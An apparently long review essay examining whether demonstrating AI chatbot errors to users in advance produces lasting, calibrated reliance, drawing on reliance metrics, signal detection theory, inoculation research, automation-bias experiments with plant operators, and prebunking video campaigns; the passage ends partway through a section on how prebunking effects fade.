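# Warning users about AI errors in advance: does it produce lasting, calibrated reliance?

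## What calibrated reliance means and why inoculation might produce it

Prebunking means preparing people for misleading content or errors before they meet them, usually by showing them a weakened example and explaining what is wrong with it. Psychologists developed the idea for persuasion and later applied it to misinformation. Chatbots built on large language models (programs that generate text) pose a similar problem, since their wrong answers often read exactly like their right ones. Showing users some failures early might lead them to check answers better afterwards, or it might only make them distrust the system and reject even its correct answers. No known experiment tests the whole claim that advance warnings produce lasting, calibrated reliance. The evidence comes from related research, such as work on training plant operators, videos against misinformation and written warnings.

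In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information that its website's chatbot had given a customer. The correct information was elsewhere on the same site. A separate question is what a person in the customer's position does between reading such an answer and acting on it.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that the answer may be wrong or may need a check. Verification is checking it against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the person decides. These don't always go together. A customer may doubt the answer but follow it anyway because the flight leaves tonight. Another may check the policy page, read the wrong paragraph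 and be reassured. A third may dislike chatbots and ignore the answer without finding anything wrong with it. The third customer avoids the error, so an experimenter who recorded only the final decision, as most of those in the review did, would count this as a success.

Readers can become sceptical of an answer for two reasons. They may notice that it contradicts itself or something they know. They may also see nothing wrong with the answer but know that these systems get that kind of content wrong, such as citations or policy details. Demonstrating a failure could in principle encourage both kinds of scepticism, because an example can show what an error looks like and where errors tend to occur.

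### Overreliance, underreliance and how to count them

Overreliance is accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its answer when it is right. Both are actions rather than feelings. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* with a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the adviser's advice because it is the best option available. Calibrated reliance is accepting, checking or rejecting answers according to how likely they are to be wrong and how serious an error would be.

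Counting is trickier than the definitions suggest. Suppose the user and the system both arrive at the same wrong answer. Did the system mislead the user? Nobody can tell, because the user would have got there alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice, then let them revise, and they count only the cases in which the two disagreed at the start. Two ratios come out of this:

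- **RAIR** (relative AI reliance): of the cases where the user was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer.
- **RSR** (relative self-reliance): of the cases where the user was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the user held firm.

A perfect user would score 1 on both. Whatever RAIR lacks of 1 is underreliance, and whatever RSR lacks of 1 is overreliance.

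In their own experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a support vector machine, an older kind of text classifier. The researchers picked the 16 reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Among people who saw the bare advice, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%. Schemmer and colleagues read the high RSR as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. That reading is doubtful. An RSR of 72% means that people gave in to wrong advice 28% of the time, and they gave in to right advice 30% of the time. They switched about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, which looks a lot more like stubbornness than like judgement. (When the system also highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 39% while RSR stayed near 69%, so a small gap did open up.)

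The two ratios should be read together, but many experiments don't allow it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Thirteen reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance; ten used RAIR and nine used RSR. Both ratios also require a first answer from the user, which limits their use for chatbots because people often ask a chatbot when they don't have an answer.

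### Discrimination and the response criterion

For those cases it is simpler to count which answers people reject. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s for this kind of data, separates how well an observer tells two kinds of thing apart from how readily the observer gives one of the two responses. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for testing people's skill at working with AI, applies the theory to checking AI drafts.

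Let H be the share of wrong answers that a user rejects, and F the share of right answers that the same user rejects. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination, the user's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. When d′ is zero, the user rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate. The second, c, is the response criterion, which reflects how readily the user calls an answer wrong, regardless of its quality. A user with a high c rarely rejects anything, and as c falls, the user rejects more answers, both right and wrong.

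For example, a user might receive 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The user handles an answer correctly by accepting it if it is right or rejecting it if it is wrong.

| User | H | F | d′ | c | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Handled correctly (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 8 | 72 | 80 |
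| Blanket distrust | 0.60 | 0.22 | 1.03 | 0.26 | 12 | 62.4 | about 74 |
| Better discrimination | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 12 | 72 | 84 |

At first the user handles 80 answers correctly, which is also what a user would get by accepting everything. Then suppose a lesson about AI failures makes this person suspicious across the board. They catch 12 errors instead of 8. That is a 50% improvement, and it is all that a study of caught errors would report. But they also throw away almost 18 right answers instead of 8, so the total drops to about 74, and d′ hasn't moved. This is blanket distrust: a shift of the criterion towards rejection with no gain in discrimination. A lesson that taught the same user what errors look like could produce the same 12 catches without the extra losses. H is 0.60 in both rows, so only F tells the two lessons apart. (The criterion falls in the last row as well,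 which means that a lower c on its own proves nothing. The telling sign is a lower c with a flat d′.)

Whether the distrustful user is worse off depends on the stakes. Going from the first row to the second buys four more caught errors for about 9.6 more rejected right answers, a good trade once missing an error costs more than 2.4 times as much as rejecting a right answer for nothing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the general rule. A user should reject an answer when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one, where

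β* = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (what is at stake in a right answer ÷ what is at stake in a wrong one)

The stake in each case is the value of handling the answer correctly plus the harm of getting it wrong. With 80 right answers, 20 wrong ones and equal stakes, β* is 4. For a user whose d′ is 1.03, the best criterion is then about 1.35, well above the 0.77 in the first row. The user who lets 12 of the 20 errors through is therefore a little too suspicious for these stakes, but moving to the best criterion would only raise the number of answers handled correctly from 80 to between 81 and 82. If a missed error is three times as bad as a needless rejection, the best criterion is about 0.28, close to the distrustful user's.

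*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same distinction in terms of payoffs. It separates what people lose by following the AI too often or too seldom from what they lose by failing to tell when to follow it and when not to. In the example, nearly all the available gain would come from telling these cases apart, but that gain isn't always available. Schemmer and colleagues point out that random errors give a person no basis for telling good advice from bad. The best policy is then to follow the AI always if it does better than the person on average, and never if it does worse. A lesson on where a model fails can raise d′ only to the extent that the model fails in ways a user can learn to recognise.

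Short tests measure d′ poorly. If a person catches all five planted errors, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number planted, which makes z(H) finite but leaves the estimate of d′ rough.

### When a check pays

So far the user has had two options, to accept or to reject. The airline's customer had a third, which was to look at the policy page. If a check would reveal the error, it pays when

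p × L > k

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, L is the loss that catching the error would avert, and k is the cost of the check. Say that a wrong answer would waste an hour of work and a check takes five minutes. If one answer in five is wrong, the expected loss from not checking is 12 minutes, and the check is worth it. If one in twenty is wrong, the expected loss is three minutes, and it isn't. The break-even point is one in twelve.

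Under the same time assumptions, a user who checks all 100 answers in the table spends 500 minutes and avoids 1,200 minutes of wasted work. This user would look deeply distrustful in a log of their clicks, but they accept all 80 right answers and reject all 20 wrong ones. Heavy checking can therefore be well calibrated, so an increase in checking after people see a model fail is not enough to show that they distrust it.

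In practice, some errors are harder to check for than others. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a quick look catches the conspicuous errors, while the rest require redoing the calculation, consulting an outside source or asking an expert, each of which takes more effort than the last. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns AI agents deciding whether to act on stored information, proves that a check has no value if none of its possible results would change the decision. The same reasoning applies to people, since someone who has resolved to accept everything or reject everything has no reason to check. Blanket distrust, taken far enough, should therefore reduce checking.

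People do seem to weigh effort against stakes in roughly this way. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people overrely on AI less when a correct answer is clearly worth the effort, as with an email to one's boss, than on a task like judging the mood of a tweet. How much checking is worthwhile also depends on the AI's error rate, which changes over time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, argues that as agents improve, checks matter less for catching frequent errors and more for keeping users from becoming wholly complacent. This complicates the hope for a lasting effect, because a user who remembers the lesson perfectly may still be badly calibrated if they check as often as last year's model required.

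### Inoculation theory

The reason to expect early demonstrations to help comes from research on persuasion. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, William McGuire (1961) observed that people avoid arguments against what they believe. They therefore stay confident in beliefs that nobody around them disputes but are unprepared to defend them, much as a person raised in a germ-free environment has little immunity to disease. On this view, exposure to a weakened version of the opposing case should prompt people to build defences before they meet the full version.

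McGuire tested this on 168 students at the University of Illinois, using four health beliefs that students took for granted, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. Some students read a message with further reasons for the belief. Others read one that mentioned two arguments against it and refuted both. A full attack on the belief followed in the same two-hour session. On a scale from 1 to 15, belief was 12.44 among students who read nothing and 9.94 among those who faced the attack with no defence. Among students who had first read the refutation, belief was 12.16 if the attack used the arguments they had seen refuted, but 9.96 if it used new ones, about the same as with no defence.

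Students who read only supporting reasons had a belief score of 10.54 after the attack. Before any attack, they had scored higher than students who read the refutation (13.48 against 11.30), so measuring belief only right after the lesson would have favored the treatment that protected it less.

Later writers describe inoculation as having two parts. Threat, the realisation that one's belief is open to attack, motivates people to defend it, and rebuttal in advance gives them the means. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment, originally run by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis. They tested 679 students at Dutch universities, who encountered the attack two to seven days after the lesson. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, compared with 2.40 among those who had read supporting reasons and 2.22 among those who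 had read nothing. The result was weaker for one of the two beliefs, about antibiotics, where inoculated students did not differ reliably from those who had read nothing.

These students only read the rebuttals, which is the passive form of inoculation. In the active form, people produce something themselves. McGuire and Papageorgis had some participants write instead of read, and the results were about the same. Newer versions include games in which players compose misleading posts.

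This idea appeals to people who worry about chatbots because someone who has used one for weeks without noticing a mistake is in something like the germ-free state. Seeing the chatbot fail supplies the threat, and an explanation of the failure supplies the rebuttal. The two parts probably have different effects. The threat alone gives users a reason to be wary, and wary users may check more answers or simply reject more of them. Only the explanation could help them tell a wrong answer from a right one.

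### Where the analogy strains

Unlike a persuader, a language model that gets a baggage rule wrong has no motive. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026), which proposes inoculating people against AI errors, acknowledges this difference and attributes the distortion to the way developers optimise models for users' approval. The difference matters because McGuire's students already held a belief that the attack contradicted. A customer asking about an airline's policy usually has no such belief, so a wrong answer doesn't conflict with anything they think and doesn't make them suspicious.

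Most of a chatbot's answers are also right, and the classic experiments are of little help here. In McGuire's study, the experimenter wrote every attack as propaganda, without regard for the evidence. A student who dismissed all of it would have got a perfect score, but the same habit does badly in the second row of the table. In signal detection terms, the design measures H but not F, because no inoculated student was given a sound objection to annual check-ups to see whether they would dismiss that too.

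Calibrated reliance also differs from inoculation in its aim. Fransen and colleagues see a gap between McGuire's inoculation, which strengthens a person's existing belief, and modern prebunking, which teaches people to recognise manipulation. Calibrated reliance is even further from McGuire's aim, because it is a skill, as Komissarov also notes, and the user has to apply it to each answer, including the correct ones.

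This makes the students' failure to resist new arguments the most worrying of McGuire's results. If lessons about AI work the same way, a user who has seen a model invent a citation will watch for invented citations but still accept its arithmetic errors. McGuire had found broader protection in two other studies, which left two days or a week between the lesson and the attack, and he suggested that people need time to think up their own defences. But on this account, they used that time to gather support for something they already believed. A chatbot user has no such belief to defend, and it isn't clear what would take its place.

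## Plant operators who met automation failures in training

Pilots, ship's officers and plant operators have long worked with automated systems that are nearly always right, and many stop checking them after a while. Psychologists call it complacency when an operator checks a system less than its reliability warrants. Complacency can lead to omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the system did not report it, and commission errors, in which the operator acts on the system's wrong advice. Researchers call both automation bias.

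In the 2000s a group around the psychologist Dietrich Manzey at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested a possible remedy by letting the automation fail while people were still learning to use it. The participants were mostly engineering students, not working operators, and the system was nothing like a chatbot. But the experiments are closely relevant to the question about chatbots because they compared people who had seen failures with people who had only heard that failures might occur. They also recorded both what people checked and what they decided.

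### The task and the measure of checking

Participants ran AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life support system. Its subsystems keep conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and lists the steps for dealing with it. The operator sends a repair order, which takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right.

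Operators could check the diagnosis themselves, but this took some effort. They had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading, which disappeared after ten seconds. Meanwhile, they had to write down a gas level every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared.

The software logged every click, so the researchers could measure checking directly. For each diagnosis, they identified the readings needed to confirm or refute it. Each operator's score was the share of those readings they opened before sending the repair order, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). When the aid reported no fault, there was no diagnosis to check, so the researchers instead counted how many readings the operator opened per minute.

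A full check is a stricter standard than the definition of complacency implies. If an aid is very reliable, skipping a few readings can be sensible, and operators do seem to do this. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguished readings that were merely useful from those an operator needed to decide whether the aid was right. Over two hours with a reliable aid, people opened fewer and fewer of the useful readings but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. A low score on the broader measure therefore partly reflects operators skipping readings they did not need.

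### Seeing failures and hearing about them

In an experiment reported in 2006, the Berlin group first tested the effect of wrong diagnoses, which some trainees encountered while learning to use a diagnostic aid. The others were only told that the aid might fail. As Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recount in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), the trainees who had encountered the failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But while the aid reported no fault, they looked at the readings no more often than the other trainees.

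In a study of 24 people published in 2008, failures during training again reduced complacency. Manzey and colleagues reported that 21% of the participants still followed a wrong diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues then reversed the 2006 experiment, so that the aid missed faults in training instead of misdiagnosing them. Twenty-four engineering students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. For the other half, the aid caught all ten.

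The test followed in the same session, lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. One student had ignored the instructions, so the results cover the other 23.

| | Only heard that failures might occur | Also experienced missed alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
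| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked fault 10 (first missed alarm) | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked fault 13 (second missed alarm) | 22% | 18% |
| Share of relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis at fault 14 | about 74% | about 74% |

At the first missed alarm, experience made a very large difference. The other students had heard a warning that same day, with an instruction to cross-check, and four out of five still overlooked the fault. (Every student got the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped at all. It shows only that a warning did much less than a warning plus two failures, which is worth remembering when it comes to written warnings about AI.)

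The difference had nearly disappeared by the second missed alarm. The students who had only heard about failures had now experienced one, and their rate of omission errors fell from 80% to 22%. So the training seems to have taught something that students would have learned anyway the first time the aid failed. It spared most of the students who received it that first error, which matters mainly if that error is serious. The percentages also come from very few people, since 18% here means two out of 11.

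### Protection that did not spread

None of this carried over to the aid's diagnoses. The students who had experienced missed alarms checked the diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students and were just as likely to follow the wrong one.

The equal rates at fault 14 would be weak evidence on their own, because by then both groups had experienced missed alarms during the test. The checking scores are more convincing because they come from the first nine faults, when only one group had ever seen the aid fail. Fault 14 is still informative, because about three quarters of the students accepted the aid's diagnosis even though it had missed the previous fault entirely.

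In the 2006 experiment, the pattern was reversed. Wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses, but did not make them keep watch while the aid reported nothing. The second finding came from an exploratory analysis, so the later experiment is the better test. Earlier work by Muir and Moray (1996) had suggested the opposite, that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another.

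Bahner and colleagues reasonably regard this specificity as desirable, because appropriate trust requires people to tell the reliable parts of a system from the unreliable ones. With blanket distrust, students who had seen the alarm fail would have become suspicious of the diagnoses too. But in this experiment the diagnoses also turned out to be fallible, and the training had not prepared the students for that. McGuire's students had been just as unprepared for arguments they had not seen refuted.

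Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function. This is easy enough for an aid with two functions, but a chatbot has a great many, and it isn't obvious where one kind of failure ends and the next begins.

### One failure against twenty successes

The 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues includes a larger experiment, with 88 engineering students, on how automation bias develops over time. The aid now carried out the repairs itself once the operator had confirmed its diagnosis. For half the students, the first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then saw either five correct diagnoses in half an hour or 20 in two hours, before a final wrong one. The experimenters had told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check it. They also said the session would last two and a half hours, so that nobody could guess when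 it would end.

Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an early failure (20.5%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (4.5%). The early failure also increased checking. In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen it opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among the others. Neither figure declined reliably from one half-hour to the next.

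Students' ratings of their trust in the aid, by contrast, fell sharply after the early failure. They recovered slowly as the aid kept being right, but never reached the level of students who had seen no failure. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, who first reported the experiment in *Misuse of automation* (2010), estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one early mistake.

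They use two feedback loops to explain how trust changes. In the first, the aid gives good advice, so the operator trusts it more and checks it less. When nothing bad happens, the operator checks even less. In the second loop, which is much stronger, the aid fails, so the operator trusts it less and checks it more.

One failure may matter so much because people expect machines to be perfect. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) calls this expectation a "perfect automation" schema and suggests that it makes people underestimate good but imperfect automation. Research on algorithm aversion later examined a similar reaction.

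But the imbalance need not be irrational. Suppose an operator thinks the aid is right either 99% or 80% of the time, and isn't sure which. The better aid is about 1.24 times as likely to give a correct diagnosis (0.99 ÷ 0.80), while the worse aid is 20 times as likely to give a wrong one (0.20 ÷ 0.01). Because 1.24 to the 14th power is about 20, the operator would need about 14 correct diagnoses to cancel out one failure. With these made-up but plausible numbers, sound reasoning gives an imbalance not far from the one the Berlin group observed.

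The results do not fully fit the loops. If each success makes an operator a little more careless, students should have made more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. Among those who had seen no early failure, six out of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five successes and three out of 22 after 20. The difference could easily be chance, but it does not support the idea that carelessness builds up. Two hours may be too short for the effect to appear. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real workplaces these effects develop over months and years.

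### Trust, checking and attention

Trust ratings seem a poor guide to whether a user is well calibrated at a given moment, which affects how to read other studies. The Berlin group's trust ratings alone would have suggested that the effect of the early failure was wearing off, but checking hardly changed in the same two hours. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), a more recent experiment, found that trust depended on how reliable the automation was at the start but did not follow later changes in its reliability.

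Judging by commission errors, the students who met an early failure rejected 95.5% of the aid's wrong diagnoses, compared with 79.5% for the others. Manzey and colleagues don't report how many correct diagnoses each group rejected, so readers can't calculate discrimination (d′) to check whether the early failure made the students better judges of the aid or only warier. Blanket distrust seems unlikely, because these students opened more readings, whereas a distrustful operator who overruled the aid without looking would open fewer. They also took no longer to decide than the others.

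Opening the right readings did not always stop students from following a wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped a necessary reading and five had opened them all. When the researchers stopped the simulation and questioned them, four of these five could not correctly report what they had just seen. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could give no clear reason.

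Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It also occurred in the paper's first experiment, where 18 of 42 people followed a wrong diagnosis and 11 of those 18 had opened all the necessary readings. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the numbers stopped fitting the diagnosis, while those who missed it moved on at their usual pace. In a control group that worked without an aid, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the problem was well within the participants' abilities.

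This makes clicks a less reliable measure of success. A lesson could get people to open the source behind a chatbot's answer every time without getting them to read it. The rise in the share of readings opened, from 92.0% to 97.4%, also seems too small to account for a drop from nine errors to two. Some of the early failure's benefit may have come from people paying closer attention to what they opened, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

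Unlike most chatbot users, the participants had also spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had passed a test on it. They all therefore knew how to check the aid, whether or not they had seen it fail. In terms of inoculation theory, the failure only had to supply the threat. Seeing a failure might do much less for people who don't know how to check an answer.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

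Parasuraman and Manzey published a review of the field, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, in 2010, the same year as the first report of the 88-person experiment. According to the review's summary, automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and occurs in experts as well as beginners. This seems to contradict the experiments Manzey was also running, in which training did reduce the bias.

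Much of it depends on the meaning of "prevented". No training in the Berlin experiments eliminated the errors. Two of 11 students still overlooked missed alarms after experiencing them in training, and two of 44 still followed a wrong diagnosis after an early failure. The evidence on instructions agrees with the review almost entirely. The Berlin researchers warned all the students in these experiments to check the aid, and among those who received only the warning, the share who fell for its first failure ranged from about 20% to 80%.

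The review also concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The experiments are compatible with this, because practice with an aid that never fails drives the first feedback loop. Practice that includes failures is a different treatment, and Manzey and colleagues cite the review when they suggest building such failures into operator training. But the experiments would contradict the review's statement about training if it meant that training cannot even reduce automation bias. They support the narrower claim that experiencing a failure makes people less likely to be caught by another failure of the same sort, at least for the next two hours.

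Attention explains part of the complacency that remains after training. The review finds that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and experiencing a failure in training does not reduce that competition. An operator may remember that the aid can be wrong and still glance at a reading without taking it in, because the next gas level is due in ten seconds.

Later experiments outside Berlin had mixed results. In one, 40 people trained for three hours with automation that was either always right or right only half the time, and then worked with automation of high or low reliability. The training had little influence on their later performance or complacency, and they became complacent when the automation in the test was highly reliable. This fits the Berlin result at fault 13, where one real failure had most of the effect that the training had. Users of a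 system that fails often are regularly reminded that it can fail. An early demonstration probably adds more when failures are rare, but then people also have to remember it for longer.

In another experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours with automation that either worked perfectly, misdiagnosed faults or failed to detect them. A week later, all of them worked for three hours with automation that made both kinds of mistake. Those who had trained with undetected faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, as the Berlin results would predict. Wrong diagnoses also caused far more errors than undetected faults did. This is discouraging for chatbots, because most of their mistakes resemble wrong diagnoses in that the user gets a plausible answer. The differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the test. The gap in protection between the groups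 seems to have lasted a week, but this is weaker evidence that the protection itself lasted.

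## Prebunking videos on YouTube and Instagram, and how long their effects last

Automation researchers followed their trainees for a week at most. Misinformation researchers have measured the effects of a short lesson a month later and, in one case, five months later. They have also tested such lessons outside the laboratory by buying ads on YouTube and Instagram. None of these experiments involved users catching an AI system's mistakes, but they provide much more detailed evidence on how quickly the effects of a brief lesson fade and what slows this.

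### What a prebunking video contains

McGuire's experiments had mixed results on whether refuting some arguments against a belief also protects people from new ones. Even where it does, nobody can prepare people separately for every false claim. Most prebunking videos therefore target a technique that many false claims share. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made videos about five such techniques: emotionally manipulative language, arguments that contradict each other, false dilemmas (presenting two options as the only ones), scapegoating, and attacks on a person rather than their argument.

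Each video begins with the threat part of inoculation, a warning that people may try to mislead viewers. The rebuttal then explains how the technique works and why it misleads. Finally, viewers see the technique in a harmless form, which the researchers call a "microdose". The microdose for contradictory arguments comes from the cartoon series *Family Guy*. The examples are funny, fictitious and unpolitical so that no viewer feels their own side is being attacked. Some later videos add a summary and a call to action. The videos run from about 20 seconds to nearly two minutes. Viewers only watch them, so this is passive inoculation.

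### A day later on YouTube

In the laboratory, these videos had a fairly large effect. On average, they improved people's ability to name a technique by about half a standard deviation. (Psychologists write this as Cohen's *d* = 0.50. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, and a different quantity from the d′ of signal detection theory.)

Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran the videos as advertisements on YouTube, aimed at people in the United States who watched political news. Within about a day, viewers and a randomly chosen control group received a single question asking which of four options was the technique used in a headline. The researchers collected 22,632 answers, with a median delay of 18.4 hours. People who had seen a video chose correctly about 5 percentage points more often.

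With so many answers, chance is unlikely to explain the effect, but the effect is small. Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two proportions, was 0.09, just under the minimum of 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance. For every 100 people who saw a video, about five more could name the trick the next day. That may still be worthwhile for an advertisement that costs very little to show, but it is much smaller than the effect in the laboratory.

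Every headline in the field test used a manipulative technique, so a viewer who had started to see manipulation everywhere could have scored as well as one who had learned to recognise it. The test also didn't record what people did afterwards, such as whether they shared a post or looked something up.

### Five months later on Instagram

Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, tried the same approach on Instagram, where people scroll quickly. In February 2025 they showed a 19-second advertisement to 375,597 users in the United Kingdom aged 18 to 34. It used an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", to warn them about posts that play on their emotions.

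Between one and ten days later, a poll appeared in some users' feeds. It showed a fictitious headline and asked whether the technique was fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of the 403 respondents who had watched the video, 59.6% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of the 403 in a control group. In July, five months after the campaign, the researchers ran the poll again, and 66.4% of 244 viewers answered correctly, compared with 44.0% of 432 people in the control group. The gap was 21 percentage points in February and 22 in July, so the effect appeared not to have faded.

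No other effect in this literature has lasted as well. The biggest problem with the study's design is that the two groups were not comparable. Instagram does not let advertisers assign users at random, so the researchers assigned them by birth month, with people born in April, July or October as controls. This is a sensible substitute, since birth month should not affect how well people spot fearmongering. But the researchers then polled only viewers who had watched at least half of the video (45,285 people, or 12% of those who saw the advertisement) and applied no such filter to the control group. Viewers who watched that much of an advertisement about manipulation were probably already more interested in the subject.

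Viewers also answered a larger share of the polls they were shown, about 0.85% compared with 0.34% in the control group. Van der Linden and colleagues argue that choosing to answer should bias both groups equally, but viewers were two and a half times as likely to answer. With rates this low, even a slight difference in who responds could greatly affect the results.

This also casts doubt on the one result that comes close to measuring whether people check information. A link below the poll led to more information about prebunking, and viewers clicked on it about three times as often as the control group (0.31% against 0.11%). The researchers take this as a sign that prebunking encourages people to seek information. But the viewers also answered the poll two and a half times as often, so they would probably have clicked on more links anyway.

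The poll was crude, because Instagram allows only one question with two possible answers. Someone who guesses will be right half the time, but the control group was right only 38% of the time, so something must have drawn them to the wrong answer. Perhaps they thought the headline was untrue and picked the option with the word "false" in it. More than half of the gap between the viewers and the control group comes from the control group scoring below chance. The viewers scored only about ten points above chance.

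The July result has a further weakness. Instagram could not tell the researchers whether the same people answered both times, and given the size of the audience they probably did not. Both groups also scored about six points higher than in February, although nobody had taught the control group anything in the meantime, so the people who answered in July may have been somewhat different. The researchers suggest that more motivated users may have responded to the second poll. A lasting lesson would produce a gap that persists for five months, but so would an existing difference in skill between people who watch such videos and people who don't, since there is no reason to expect that difference to fade.

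Even if the whole gap was real, it applied only to the 12% of users who watched at least half of the video. If the others learned nothing, the average gain among everyone who saw the advertisement was between two and three points.

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, funded the study, and three of the five authors work for Reality Team, which helped run the campaign. The researchers report most of these limits, but Google has shown prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people and has an interest in the results.

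### Twelve European countries

The largest prebunking campaign so far ran before the European elections of June 2024 and reached more than 120 million YouTube users. Its three videos covered scapegoating, discrediting opponents through personal attacks, and taking information out of context. Google's own polls on YouTube found an average improvement of 1.53%.

*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the same videos under controlled conditions a few months later. Nearly 20,000 people aged 45 and over watched one of the 50-second videos, a 20-second version (in France, Germany and Italy only) or, as a control, highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. They judged a series of posts and headlines straight afterwards, but were not tested again later. Each item had a manipulative and a harmless version, and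 each person saw one of the two at random. The study therefore also shows how the videos affected judgments of harmless content, which the YouTube study did not.

Participants rated how manipulative each item was on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had watched a 50-second video rated manipulative items slightly higher than the control group did, and rated harmless items the same. This is the right pattern, but the gap between the two kinds of item grew by only 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 20-second versions, only the one about discrediting had a detectable effect. In separate analyses of the surveys, the gap widened in just five of the 12 countries.

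Participants also had to name the technique, choosing from the correct answer, two decoys and "none of the above". The effects were larger but less encouraging. All six videos made people better at naming the technique in manipulative items (*d* from 0.10 to 0.36), but also more likely to find one in harmless items (*d* from 0.09 to 0.24). Based on the spread of the scores, the 50-second scapegoating video led people to label roughly 14 more of every 100 manipulative items correctly and roughly eight more of every 100 harmless items wrongly. For the 20-second decontextualisation video, the figures were about ten and nine, which leaves almost no net gain.

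Biddlestone and colleagues measured what they call technique discernment by subtracting the share of correct answers on harmless items from the share of correct answers on manipulative ones. Mislabeling harmless items therefore raises a person's score, so the reported improvements of 0.14 to 0.38 standard deviations partly reflect mistakes on harmless items.

The authors do discuss the mislabelling. They suggest that the decoys confused people or that the harmless items measured the skill unreliably, and they point out that the ratings from 1 to 7 showed no rise in suspicion. These are fair points, though the control group faced the same decoys. (Researchers disagree about whether prebunking in general improves people's judgement or only makes them more suspicious.)

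A few hundred participants remembered seeing one of the videos during the campaign. They were the most confident in their ability to detect manipulation, but they did worse than people who had never seen the videos. Biddlestone and colleagues conclude that people need reminders. It is hard to conclude anything from this comparison, because participants were not randomly assigned to see the campaign, and people who readily answer "yes" to a survey question may differ in other ways. Still, it gives no sign of a benefit lasting three months.

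The researchers also excluded everyone who failed an attention check, nearly 30% of participants in the average survey. This made the videos look more effective than they would with a YouTube audience, which includes inattentive people.

### How fast the effects fade

The best evidence on how long prebunking's effects last comes from five experiments with 11,759 people in the United States, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared three kinds of prebunking. Unlike in the Instagram study, they assigned people at random and knew who had returned for follow-up.

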